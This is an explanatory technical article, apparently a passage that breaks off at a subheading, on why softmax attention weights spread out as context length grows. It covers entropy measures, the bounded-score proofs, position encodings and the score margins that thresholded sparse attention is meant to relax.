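# Why softmax attention disperses as context grows, and how thresholded sparse attention tries to prevent it

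## Attention weights and how their spread is measured

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, in a language model). Its attention operation lets each token draw information from the others. For each token, the network scores the tokens it may draw on, and the softmax function converts those scores into positive weights that add up to one. Because the total is fixed, a token that holds half the weight in a ten-word sentence tends to hold a smaller share in a long document, where it competes with far more tokens. Researchers call this dispersion. Thresholded sparse attention, one family of remedies, gives a weight of exactly zero to every token whose score falls below a cut-off, so that large amounts of irrelevant text don't reduce the weight on relevant tokens.

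### From score to weighted sum

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and the form of attention that most later work builds on. Each token enters a layer as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The layer multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query is a search term, the key is a label to match it against, and the value is the content the label describes.

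The score of token $j$ for a given query is the dot product of the query $q$ with the key $k_j$, divided by the square root of their length $d$:

$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with $d$. If the components of both vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$. With $d = 64$, as in the original model, a typical product is around 8 in size, and the division brings it back to around 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that larger scores would push softmax into a region where its gradients, which training relies on, are extremely small.

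Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, and the weights mix the values into one output vector:

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(s_j/\theta)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} \exp(s_k/\theta)}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j v_j$$

Here $n$ is the context length, the number of tokens the query can attend to, and $\theta$ is the temperature, which is 1 by default. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, since the ratio of two weights is $\exp((s_i - s_j)/\theta)$. At temperature 1, a token whose score is 2 higher than another's gets about 7.4 times the weight. Lowering the temperature concentrates the weights on the highest-scoring token, while raising it makes them more even. Because an exponential is never zero, every token with a finite score gets some weight.

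A layer runs several copies of this computation in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices. The original model had eight per layer. Each head has its own weights for each query, so a model's attention to a text consists of many separate distributions.

Models that write text from left to right use a causal mask, which sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity so that their weights are zero. The tenth token therefore has $n = 10$, and the last token can attend to the whole text. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that such a model's predictions depend on the last token, so the query that matters most for the answer also has the most tokens competing for attention weight.

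### Four numbers for one row of weights

A query that attends to five tokens might have scores of 3, 1, 0, 0 and −1. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 20.09, 2.72, 1, 1 and 0.37, which add up to 25.17. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of 0.798, 0.108, 0.040, 0.040 and 0.015. The output is about 80% the first token's value vector and 20% a mix of the other four.

The usual measure of how widely such weights spread is Shannon entropy:

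$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j \log p_j$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A token with zero weight contributes nothing. In the example, the five tokens contribute 0.180, 0.240, 0.128, 0.128 and 0.062, for a total of 0.74 nats. Entropy ranges from 0, when one token holds all the weight, to $\log n$, when all $n$ weights are equal. For five tokens, the maximum is 1.61 nats.

Entropy in nats is hard to picture, so it helps to convert it to an effective number of tokens, $e^H$. Equal weights on $k$ tokens have an entropy of $\log k$, which is why *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) treats entropy as roughly the logarithm of the number of attended tokens. The effective number is therefore the number of equally weighted tokens that would have the same entropy, which is 2.09 in the example. Normalised entropy, $H / \log n$, always lies between 0 and 1, and is 0.46 here. The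 support is the set of tokens whose weight is not exactly zero, here all five.

The table shows these measures for the same scores at three temperatures, for equal weights, and for a version that keeps only the two highest scores before applying softmax.

| Weights from | Five weights | Support size | Entropy (nats) | Normalised entropy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, θ = 0.5 | 0.977, 0.018, 0.002, 0.002, 0.0003 | 5 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 1.13 |
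| Softmax, θ = 1 | 0.798, 0.108, 0.040, 0.040, 0.015 | 5 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 2.09 |
| Softmax, θ = 2 | 0.513, 0.189, 0.114, 0.114, 0.069 | 5 | 1.34 | 0.83 | 3.81 |
| Equal scores | 0.2 each | 5 | 1.61 | 1 | 5 |
| Top two only, θ = 1 | 0.881, 0.119, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 1.44 |

Softmax gives every token in the context a nonzero weight, so the support is always the whole context and its size doesn't measure concentration. The support size becomes useful when a method can set weights to exactly zero, because entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the support size. A head that keeps at most 100 tokens has an entropy of at most about 4.6 nats, whether the context has a thousand tokens or a million.

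Entropy is normalised because its maximum rises with the number of tokens in view, so a token late in a text can have higher entropy than an early one for that reason alone. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), which studies attention during reasoning, found that tokens with high raw entropy seemed to draw on much more distant text than other tokens, but the gap became much smaller when the analysis covered only the first 512 tokens of each response. Entropy also does not measure distance. A head has higher entropy when it spreads its weight evenly over the nearest fifty tokens than when it puts all of it on one token ten thousand places back.

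In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 345-million-parameter softmax model on contexts of 8,192 tokens (8K) and measured its attention entropy at that length and beyond. The mean over layers and heads was 4.44 nats at 8K and 7.07 nats at 64K, corresponding to effective numbers of about 85 and 1,180 and normalised entropies of 0.49 and 0.64. The effective number grew about fourteenfold while the context grew eightfold, so on average across layers and heads, the weights became flatter as well as more numerous.

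An average like that can hide differences between heads. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) plots entropy for each head and finds that it stays below about 0.00001 nats for every query in some heads but varies with the query in others.

### What counts as dispersion

Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, give the definition used from here on. Let $f$ be any function that turns scores into weights summing to one. Then $f$ shows complete dispersion if, for every bounded sequence of scores,

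$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{H(f(s_1, \dots, s_n))}{\log n} = 1$$

"Bounded" means all the scores stay between two fixed numbers no matter how many tokens there are. Softmax meets the definition at any fixed temperature above zero.

The limit rules out any token keeping a fixed share. Suppose one token holds on to a share $w$ of the weight forever while the others split the rest evenly. The normalised entropy then tends to $1 - w$, so a head that never lets 30% of its weight go ends up at 0.7. (It gets there slowly. With 100,000 tokens the figure is still about 0.75, because logarithms grow slowly, and measurements at practical lengths need reading with that in mind.)

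The weights need not become equal, however. If scores alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely, half the tokens always have 2.7 times the weight of the other half. Normalised entropy still tends to 1, because the effective number stays at about 90% of $n$. The definition requires the effective number to keep pace with the context, at least on a logarithmic scale.

Veličković and colleagues use a looser definition, under which a head disperses if the weight on each token decays towards zero. A head can disperse in this looser sense only. For example, suppose a head spreads its weight evenly over $\sqrt{n}$ tokens, so that 100 tokens get 1% each when $n$ is 10,000. As $n$ grows, each of those weights goes to zero, which makes the head useless for picking out one token, but its normalised entropy stays at one half.

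Vasylenko and colleagues define complete dispersion as a property that must hold for every bounded sequence of scores. The opposite property, which they call concentration resilience, requires only that some bounded sequences keep normalised entropy below 1. A function can therefore be concentration-resilient and still spread its weights almost evenly on the scores that a trained model produces. Proving that a new kind of attention has this property shows that it can stay concentrated, but experiments are needed to show whether a model does so.

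### Low entropy on the wrong token

Entropy depends on the values of the weights, not on which token has which weight, so shuffling the five scores in the example leaves every number in the table unchanged. If the relevant token is the second one, with a score of 1, its weight at temperature 1 is 0.108. Halving the temperature cuts the effective number from 2.09 to 1.13, which looks like better focus, but it also cuts the relevant token's weight by a factor of six, to 0.018. Doubling the temperature would instead increase that token's weight.

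This happens in trained networks too. Veličković and colleagues show that lowering the temperature can only lower the entropy, but they warn against setting it to zero, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring item. On inputs larger than those in training, the wrong item sometimes scores highest, and a temperature of zero then removes any weight the right one had.

Hu and colleagues show more clearly that attention can stay concentrated and still miss the relevant text. They compare two designs that select a limited number of blocks of text for each query, Native Sparse Attention (NSA) and HiLS. Between 8K and 64K tokens, entropy changed by an average of only 0.31 nats in NSA and 0.20 in HiLS, against 2.64 in ordinary attention with the same positional encoding. But on a test that hides one fact in a long text, NSA ranked a block containing the fact first, in at least one place in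 the network, in 29% of cases at 8K and 10% at 64K, while HiLS did so in 95% to 100%. At 32K, NSA answered 25% of the questions correctly and HiLS answered all of them. These are small models and the ranking concerns blocks, not single tokens, but the difference in entropy is far too small to explain the gap in retrieval. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) finds that statements offering rival answers account for most of the retrieval loss that grows with length.

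### Tasks that need sharp weights

Whether dispersion is harmful depends on the task. Veličković and colleagues call a function sharp if its output depends on only a constant number of its inputs, however many there are. The maximum of a list is sharp because it equals one of the items, but the average is not, since every item contributes to it with a factor of $1/n$.

Even weights compute an exact average. A head with a normalised entropy of 1 is therefore well suited to estimating what fraction of a document's tokens are numerals, and its accuracy does not fall as the document grows. But if the task is to find the largest number in a list of 1,000, even weights give that number only a thousandth of the total weight, and later layers have to recover the answer from its small contribution to the output vector.

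The max retrieval task tests for sharp attention and is simple enough to serve as a reference case. Each item in a set has a random priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten class labels. A network with a single attention head must name the class of the item with the highest priority. It is trained on sets of at most 16 items and then tested on much larger ones. Because there is only one head, its weights show directly whether it has found the item. Looking up a password in a long file is also a sharp task, as is answering a question that depends on three sentences of a novel, because the number of relevant items stays fixed as the text grows. Summarizing the novel is not obviously a sharp task.

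### How position enters the score

The score formula does not depend on word order. Apart from the causal mask, a token has the same score at the start of a text as at the end, so most models add a positional encoding. The choice of encoding affects how the attention weights behave as the context grows.

The most common position encoding in open models is rotary position embedding (RoPE). It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position, quickly for some pairs and slowly for others. Position then affects the dot product only through the distance between the two tokens. Rotation leaves a vector's length unchanged, so RoPE cannot push scores beyond the bounds set by the vectors' lengths. On inputs longer than those in training, however, the slow pairs reach angles that did not occur in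 training, which can make retrieval fail even without dispersion.

*Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) proposed ALiBi (attention with linear biases), which leaves the vectors unchanged and subtracts a penalty from the score that grows with distance. For a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$, the penalty is $m(i - j)$, where the slope $m$ is a fixed number for each head. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. Since the penalty grows without limit, the scores are no longer bounded, and the definition of dispersion does not cover them. If all tokens match the query equally well, the effective number levels off at about 5.5 for the steepest slope and about 700 for the shallowest, however long the text. However, distant text gets almost no weight. Even in the head with the shallowest slope, a token 10,000 places back has 39 subtracted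 from its score.

The third option, called NoPE, is to add no position encoding. Models can still infer order from the causal mask, and *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) reports that a NoPE model with 1.1 billion parameters performs about as well as one with RoPE within the training length. A NoPE model's attention scores depend on content alone, with no built-in preference for nearby text.

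Current models use these methods in different combinations. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 apply RoPE in every layer, according to *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026), whereas Command R7B and SmolLM3 combine RoPE layers with NoPE layers. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) lists BLOOM among the models that use ALiBi. Vasylenko and colleagues combine ALiBi and NoPE within each layer of their test models, using ALiBi in half of the heads for local text and NoPE in the other half for retrieval at a distance.

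## Why bounded scores force softmax weights to spread

If the gap between any two scores is limited, no token's weight can exceed a fixed multiple of any other token's weight, so each weight must shrink as more tokens are added. Veličković and colleagues prove this in two steps. A lemma shows that softmax disperses whenever the scores stay within a fixed range, and a theorem shows that the scores in a standard transformer stay within such a range, however long the text is.

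### The bound on each weight

Suppose that all $n$ scores for a query lie between $m$ and $M$, and write $\delta = M - m$ for the score spread. The weight of token $k$ is a fraction. Its numerator is at most $\exp(M/\theta)$, and its denominator is a sum of $n$ terms that are each at least $\exp(m/\theta)$. Therefore

$$p_k \le \frac{\exp(M/\theta)}{n \exp(m/\theta)} = \frac{e^{\delta/\theta}}{n}$$

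The smallest possible numerator over the largest possible denominator gives a lower bound in the same way, so

$$\frac{e^{-\delta/\theta}}{n} \le p_k \le \frac{e^{\delta/\theta}}{n}$$

If the scores of $n$ tokens differ by at most $\delta$, softmax at temperature $\theta$ gives no token more than $e^{\delta/\theta}$ times an even share of $1/n$. At temperature 1 and a score spread of 3, that factor is about 20, so a token can hold at most about 0.2 of the weight among 100 tokens and 0.002 among 10,000. *Sessa* (2026) states an equivalent lemma, that no weight in a row can exceed another by more than a factor of $e^{\delta}$.

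The upper bound is slightly loose, because the token with the top score can't also have the lowest score. The largest weight a token can get is $e^{\delta/\theta} / (e^{\delta/\theta} + n - 1)$, which happens when every other token has the lowest score. This expression appears in a proof in Hahn's *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019), so the central inequality predates the research on dispersion by several years.

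A cap on the weights also sets a floor under the entropy. Entropy is the weighted average of $-\log p_j$, and the cap makes every one of those terms at least $\log n - \delta/\theta$. An average cannot be smaller than its smallest term, so

$$H \ge \log n - \frac{\delta}{\theta}, \qquad \frac{H}{\log n} \ge 1 - \frac{\delta}{\theta \log n}$$

With $\delta$ and $\theta$ fixed, the last fraction goes to zero as $n$ grows, so normalised entropy tends to 1, which is complete dispersion. The effective number of tokens is at least $n e^{-\delta/\theta}$, a fixed fraction of the context that is about 5% for a spread of 3.

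### Why the scores stay bounded

The theorem shows that in a transformer with a finite vocabulary and continuous layers, scores stay bounded as the context grows. If scores could grow with the context, the lemma would matter little.

With a finite vocabulary, the input vectors come from a finite set, which is closed and bounded. A feedforward layer applies a continuous function to each token's vector separately, and a continuous function maps a closed, bounded region onto another one. An attention layer outputs averages of value vectors with weights that add up to one, so its outputs stay inside the smallest convex region that contains those vectors, however many there are. Since the number of layers is fixed, the queries and keys of every layer stay within bounded regions that do not depend on $n$. Their dot products therefore stay between two constants. By the lemma, for any small number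 $\varepsilon$, every weight in a head is below $\varepsilon$ once $n$ exceeds $e^{\delta/\theta}/\varepsilon$.

The proof uses the fixed total of the weights in two ways. The fixed total means that more weight on one token leaves less for the others. It also keeps a layer's output, and hence the next layer's scores, from growing with the length of the text. If a layer added value vectors without averaging them, longer texts could produce larger outputs, and the proof would no longer work.

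Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, do not change the conclusion, because the sum of two bounded vectors is bounded. The argument does not require a finite vocabulary either. *SEMA* (Tran, Xue and colleagues, 2026) assumes only bounded inputs, which covers images as well as text. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (Lian, 2026) derives the bound from layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size. In the common design where every attention layer reads normalised vectors, queries and keys have a maximum length regardless of what earlier layers output.

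### What the bound allows in Gemma

The theorem doesn't specify the size of the spread. To find realistic values, Veličković and colleagues measured it in Gemma 2B and 7B, two open models from Google, using a source-code file of about 4,000 tokens. Across all heads, the spread averaged 5.69 in the 2B model and 5.82 in the 7B model, with standard deviations of 2.05 and 2.61. The table shows the largest weight a single token could have at temperature 1 for the measured spreads.

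| Spread | $\delta$ | Largest possible weight, n = 4,000 | Largest possible weight, n = 1,000,000 | Length at which the limit is one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, smallest | 0.09 | 0.0003 | 0.000001 | 2 |
| Gemma 2B, smallest | 2.28 | 0.002 | 0.00001 | 11 |
| Gemma 2B, average | 5.69 | 0.07 | 0.0003 | about 300 |
| Gemma 7B, average | 5.82 | 0.08 | 0.0003 | about 340 |
| Gemma 2B, largest | 14.78 | 0.998 | 0.72 | 2.6 million |
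| Gemma 7B, largest | 32.74 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |

A head with the average score spread cannot single out one token even in a 4,000-token file. The head with the largest score spread in Gemma 7B could put nearly all its weight on one token until the context reached about a hundred trillion tokens. By the theorem, every head with bounded scores eventually disperses as the context grows, but some do so only at lengths far beyond any context in use.

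The million-token column is calculated with the spread unchanged. A longer and more varied text has more chances to produce extreme scores, so the spread could rise, up to the ceiling in the theorem. A large spread makes concentration possible but doesn't guarantee it. If one token scores 30 below all the others, the spread is 30 and the weights are still almost even.

At a score spread of 5.69, the floor on normalised entropy is 0.31 for 4,000 tokens and 0.59 for a million. The weights must be flatter than this floor implies, because the lowest entropy actually possible at that spread is about 0.64 for 4,000 tokens and 0.79 for a million. A row reaches that minimum when about 1.6% of its tokens have the top score and the rest have the bottom score.

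Tran and colleagues report a mean $e^{\delta}$ of 295 for Gemma and a mean equivalent ratio of 280,000 for an image model called MILA, and they suggest that dispersion may set in at much smaller token counts in language models. But 295 is the exponential of Gemma's average spread, whereas the MILA figure appears to be an average of the ratios themselves, which a few heads with very large ratios can greatly raise. The maxima are close, at 2.6 million for Gemma 2B and 3.2 million for MILA, so the gap between typical heads is probably smaller than the gap between the two means.

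### From small weights to wrong answers

Hahn studied what small weights do to a whole network and proved that changing one input symbol changes the final output of a softmax transformer by at most a constant divided by $n$. This is a problem for tasks such as PARITY, where the network must decide whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s. Flipping any bit reverses the correct answer, but the network's outputs for odd and even strings become almost identical as the strings grow, and its predictions approach chance. Hahn cautioned that the result is asymptotic. For any maximum length, some transformer solves the task perfectly, though it may need more heads, more layers or larger parameters.

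Low confidence is not yet error, however. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built transformers by hand that classify strings correctly at any length. One of them checks whether a string begins with a 1. Its attention gives the first symbol a score $c$ and every other token a score of zero, and the other tokens have values of zero, so the output is

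$$s = \pm\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{e^c}{e^c + n - 1}$$

The output always has the right sign, but with $c = 1$ and $n = 1{,}000$ the network assigns the correct answer a probability of only 0.5003. Chiang and Cholak then used layer normalisation to enlarge this tiny output to a fixed size, which restores almost full confidence at any length. This works because dividing a small vector by its own standard deviation can magnify it without limit, which Hahn's smoothness assumption rules out. Practical implementations add a small constant to the variance, which limits the magnification. When the networks included that constant, their confidence still fell as strings grew.

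Veličković and colleagues identify a case where errors are unavoidable. A network with one attention head must report the highest-ranked item in its input. The input has one item $a$ and $n - 1$ copies of a lower-ranked item $b$. If $a$ gets weight $\alpha$, the head passes on

$$\alpha f(a) + (1 - \alpha) f(b)$$

where $f$ turns an item into a value vector. As $n$ grows, $\alpha$ goes to zero and this sum approaches $f(b)$, which is exactly what the head passes on when the input contains only copies of $b$. Beyond some length the network gives both inputs the same answer, and one of them is wrong.

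Finite precision gives a specific value for that length. A computer cannot distinguish the sum from $f(b)$ once $\alpha$ falls below the machine epsilon, the gap between 1 and the next larger number it can represent. The lemma guarantees this when $n$ exceeds $e^{\delta/\theta}$ divided by the epsilon. For the average Gemma 2B spread, that is about 38,000 tokens in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with an epsilon of $2^{-7}$, and about 2.5 billion in standard 32-bit arithmetic. Errors can start at much shorter lengths, because a continuous classifier may treat the two inputs alike while the computer can still distinguish them. Slower decay postpones the failure, but Veličković and colleagues note that it still occurs if the weight on $a$ falls like $(\log n)/n$.

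The proof assumes that the classifier clearly favors one answer when its input is exactly $f(b)$. In Chiang and Cholak's network, the irrelevant tokens contribute nothing, so the limit lies exactly on the boundary between the two answers, and any remaining contribution from the first symbol determines the answer, however small it is. When the irrelevant tokens themselves favor one answer, as $b$ does, a very small contribution from the first symbol is not enough to change it.

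#### Several layers

Extra layers can make dispersion worse. In a network without residual connections where every token attends to every other, if all heads in one layer have fully dispersed, every token receives the same average vector. The next layer then computes identical keys, so its score spread is zero and it can only average. The same is true of every layer after it.

Residual connections prevent this collapse by carrying each token's own vector forward, and causal masks help because early tokens attend to fewer others. The query and key matrices of a later layer can then enlarge the differences that remain between vectors. Dispersion in one layer therefore doesn't determine when the next layer will disperse, although it tends to narrow the spread of the next layer's scores.

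Veličković and colleagues argue that deep networks with residual connections must still fail eventually, because no dispersed head can bring the relevant token's information to the place where the model needs it. They offer this argument as a sketch, and it fails when the relevant token is the last one, from which the model makes its prediction. In that case, the residual connection delivers the token's vector to the output however dispersed the attention is.

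### Why sharp attention needs large parameters

A head can put off dispersion by widening its spread, but its parameters limit how far it can go. If $x_q$ is the vector from which the layer computes the query and $x_j$ the vector of token $j$, Veličković and colleagues show that

$$\delta \le 2\, \sigma_Q\, \sigma_K\, \lVert x_q \rVert \max_j \lVert x_j \rVert$$

Here $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_K$ are the largest factors by which the query and key matrices can stretch a vector, with the division by $\sqrt{d}$ absorbed into them. The limit holds because the absolute value of a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. Where layer normalisation fixes the lengths of $x_q$ and $x_j$, only a larger $\sigma_Q$ or $\sigma_K$ can raise the limit. In a small single-head model, the spread and the limit rose together during training, even though training penalised large parameters.

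In principle, a modest increase in spread is enough. Keeping the same maximum weight in a context ten times longer requires raising $\delta/\theta$ by $\log 10$, or about 2.3. But training fixes the matrices, and training only on short texts does not require a spread suited to long ones. Veličković and colleagues suggest two reasons why trained models keep their spreads small. Noisy training labels make extreme parameters less likely, and once softmax is sharp enough for the training examples, the gradient that would push irrelevant scores lower almost disappears.

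Large parameters encourage overfitting, which makes the wrong token more likely to get the highest score on an unfamiliar input. They can also make a network harder to train. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (Ram, Clarkson and colleagues, 2025) derives limits on how abruptly a layer's output can change when its inputs or parameters change. These limits grow in proportion to $e^{\delta}$, and smaller limits give better guarantees that training will converge. The guarantees are for the worst case, so a head with a large spread may still train well.

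### Where the assumptions fail

The lemma assumes a fixed temperature. If a model multiplies its scores by $\log n$, as Chiang and Cholak propose, the upper bound becomes $n^{\delta - 1}$, which no longer shrinks as $n$ grows once the spread $\delta$ reaches 1. Proposed multipliers range from $\sqrt{\log n}$ to $(\log n)^2$. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) attributes the disagreement to different assumptions about how many tokens score close to the maximum.

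The theorem also concerns global attention, in which the query can attend to the whole context. A head that sees only the latest 512 tokens has $n = 512$ in a text of any length, so a longer text does not force its weights to shrink further. Tran and colleagues extend this to any scheme that fixes the number of keys per query, and *DashAttention* (2026) proves it for softmax over the $k$ highest scores. The drawback is that a token outside the selection gets no weight.

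#### Position terms that grow with distance

RoPE keeps scores bounded, so attention still disperses. Godavarti (2026), in *Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?*, makes the consequence concrete by dividing the context into a fixed set of nearby tokens and a far set that grows. Even if all $w$ nearby tokens have the top score and all the others the bottom one, at temperature 1 the far set gets a share of

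$$\frac{n - w}{(n - w) + w e^{\delta}}$$

With 100 nearby tokens and a score spread of 5.69, distant tokens get at least about 12% of the weight when the context is 4,000 tokens long and 97% when it is a million. Godavarti also trained small models whose rotations depend on the tokens between query and key, which makes distant tokens score lower. These models maintained their performance up to 16 times the training length but got worse at extreme lengths, while ALiBi's performance stayed roughly level.

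ALiBi prevents this spread, but not every unlimited distance penalty does. Lian shows that, when content scores are bounded, the result depends on whether the weights implied by the penalty have a finite sum over all distances. ALiBi's weights shrink by a constant factor with each step back, so their sum is finite. A logarithmic penalty, $c \log(1 + d)$ at distance $d$, gives weights of $(1 + d)^{-c}$, whose sum is finite only if $c$ is greater than 1. At $c = 1$ and with equal content scores, the latest 512 tokens have 77% of the weight in a context of 4,000 tokens and 47% in a context of a million, and their share keeps falling towards zero as the context grows.

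Lian trained models with 25 million parameters (not counting embeddings) on 512 tokens and tested them at up to 16 times that length. For queries in the second half of the longest texts, the methods that must disperse according to the theory put 63% to 90% of their weight more than 512 tokens back, compared with about 91% for perfectly even weights. ALiBi and similar methods put 1% to 2% there. When the exponent $c$ was free to vary during training, most heads ended up with $c$ below 1, the range in which attention disperses.

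#### Unbounded scores that still disperse

Bounded scores are sufficient for dispersion but not necessary. Tran and colleagues prove a probabilistic version in which the exponentials of the scores are random, with a common finite mean $\mu$, and few pairs of them are positively correlated. By the law of large numbers, the softmax denominator is then close to $n\mu$, so each weight is close to its exponential divided by $n\mu$. Independent scores from a normal distribution meet these conditions even though they have no maximum. Avoiding dispersion requires structure in the scores, as in Tran and colleagues' counterexample, where the $j$-th key has a score of $\log(1/j^2)$. The exponentials are then $1/j^2$, which have a finite sum, so the first key keeps more than 60% of the weight however many keys are added.

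### Other ways of normalising attention

Nothing in the argument depends on the exponential itself. Tran and colleagues replace it with any continuous function $\phi$ that is positive over the range of scores, so that a token's weight is $\phi(s_k)$ divided by the sum of $\phi(s_j)$ over all tokens. If $\phi$ has its minimum over that range at $a$ and its maximum at $b$, then

$$\frac{\phi(a)}{n\,\phi(b)} \le p_k \le \frac{\phi(b)}{n\,\phi(a)}$$

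The choice of $\phi$ affects only how long the context must be before the bound forces the weights to spread. Linear attention, an alternative to softmax that needs less compute, keeps the scores positive and uses them directly, so $\phi(s) = s$. For scores between 1 and 10, the ratio $\phi(b)/\phi(a)$ is 10 for linear attention and about 8,100 for softmax. This fits earlier findings that linear attention focuses less well than softmax in image tasks.

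They also apply the result to differential attention, which computes two sets of softmax weights and subtracts one from the other to cancel noise. The weights in each set shrink like $1/n$, so their differences can't exceed a constant divided by $n$. This limits the absolute size of the weights but not their relative sizes. If both sets give the irrelevant tokens similar weights, the subtraction removes most of that weight, and a normalisation step afterwards could enlarge what remains, much as in Chiang and Cholak's construction. Veličković and colleagues write only that differential attention may not effectively evade dispersion.

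*SEMA* exploits dispersion. Because global attention over many tokens approaches a plain average, Tran and colleagues replace it with an average and add softmax attention within small windows. Including the average improved accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on images of 224 by 224 pixels and, without retraining, by 2.2 points at 672 by 672. The larger gain at higher resolution is consistent with the theory, but it doesn't show that full attention would have dispersed on those images.

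These results do not cover attention whose weights have no fixed total. Veličković and colleagues mention sigmoid attention, which computes each token's weight separately, and warn that such methods make it harder to rank tokens against one another. The generalised bound also requires $\phi(a)$ to be greater than zero. If low scores produce a weight of exactly zero, as in thresholded attention, the ratio $\phi(b)/\phi(a)$ has no finite value and the upper bound no longer applies.

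## How far a relevant token must outscore the rest

At a given context length, a relevant token's share of the attention weight depends on its margin, the gap between its score and the other tokens' scores. With softmax, the margin needed to keep a fixed share grows with the logarithm of the context length. A threshold only has to exceed the highest irrelevant score, which grows much more slowly than that logarithm if the irrelevant scores follow a normal distribution.

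### The margin when all rivals are equal

Suppose $k$ relevant tokens have the same score, and the other $n - k$ tokens, their rivals, all score $\Delta$ lower. Softmax depends only on score differences, so we can set the rivals' score to zero. Each rival then adds 1 to the denominator and each relevant token adds $e^{\Delta/\theta}$. Together the relevant tokens hold a share

$$c = \frac{k e^{\Delta/\theta}}{k e^{\Delta/\theta} + (n-k)}$$

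The ratio $c/(1-c)$ is therefore $k e^{\Delta/\theta}/(n-k)$, and taking logarithms gives the margin that Vasylenko and colleagues derive:

$$\Delta = \theta \log \frac{c\,(n-k)}{(1-c)\,k}$$

At temperature 1, a single relevant token must outscore the other tokens by the logarithm of their number to receive half the weight. The table gives the margin for other cases at the same temperature.

| Relevant tokens and total share | 1,000 rivals | 10,000 rivals | 100,000 rivals | 1,000,000 rivals |
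|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, 10% | 4.7 | 7.0 | 9.3 | 11.6 |
| One token, 50% | 6.9 | 9.2 | 11.5 | 13.8 |
| One token, 90% | 9.1 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 16.0 |
| Ten tokens, 50% together | 4.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 11.5 |

Multiplying the number of competing tokens by ten adds 2.3 points to both the required margin and the required score spread, and halving the temperature halves every number in the table. The margin can't exceed the spread, and putting half the weight on one token among a million would require a margin more than twice Gemma 2B's average spread.

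If a token's margin stays fixed at 10, its weight changes little until the number of rivals approaches $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and beyond that falls almost in proportion to $1/n$. The token has 96% of the weight among 1,000 rivals, 69% among 10,000, 18% among 100,000 and 2% among a million. A head can therefore look unaffected by length at every length tested and still fail on texts ten times longer.

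### Near-ties

In practice, rival tokens do not all have the same score. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the margin against all rivals together, as the relevant token's score minus the logarithm of the sum of the rivals' exponentiated scores. At temperature 1, the relevant token has at least half the weight exactly when this margin is zero or more.

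If the softmax denominator is scaled so that the relevant token contributes 1, a rival that scores $t$ lower contributes $e^{-t}$. One rival with the same score as the relevant token therefore reduces that token's weight as much as about a thousand rivals scoring 6.9 points lower, or a million scoring 13.8 points lower. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* argues on this basis that a few near-copies of the evidence can do more harm than a thousand dissimilar tokens. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) estimates from measured scores that one closely similar passage can compete as strongly as about 3,000 dissimilar ones.

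Bansal and colleagues state the effect of near-ties as a score-dilution lemma. If at least $m$ rivals score no more than $\Delta$ below the relevant token, its weight is at most

$$\frac{1}{1 + m e^{-\Delta}}$$

The proof leaves all other rivals out of the denominator, which can only increase the calculated weight, so the result is an upper bound. One exact tie limits the weight to at most 50%, and ten rivals within one point limit it to at most 21%, even in a short text. If a fixed fraction of the tokens score within a fixed distance of the relevant one, the number of close rivals, $m$, grows with the context and the upper bound goes to zero.

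Their second lemma, the logarithmic margin requirement, gives a guarantee. A token that outscores every rival by at least

$$\log \frac{(n-1)(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

has a weight of at least $1 - \varepsilon$. This is the earlier formula with $k = 1$ and $c = 1 - \varepsilon$, applied to the nearest rival. The condition is always sufficient, but it is necessary only in the worst case, when all the rivals are as close as the nearest one. If one rival is 2 points behind and a million others are 20 points behind, the relevant token still has 88% of the weight, although the lemma would ask for a margin of 15.8 to guarantee that much.

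Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how many tokens lie at each distance from the top score. Hayase and Karakida define $N(t)$ as the number of tokens, including the highest-scoring one, whose score is within $t$ of the maximum. Softmax gives a token at distance $t$ a weight $e^{-t/\theta}$ times that of the top token, so a row can stay concentrated only if $N(t)$ does not outgrow $e^{t/\theta}$. At temperature 1, that allows roughly 150 tokens within 5 points of the top and 22,000 within 10. They prove that, in the limit, entropy goes to zero if $1/\theta$ becomes much larger than the largest value of $\log N(t)/t$ in the row, and the top two weights become indistinguishable if it becomes much smaller. With equal rivals, that largest value is $\log n / \Delta$, so the required margin is again logarithmic in $n$.

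#### Changing the margin for one text

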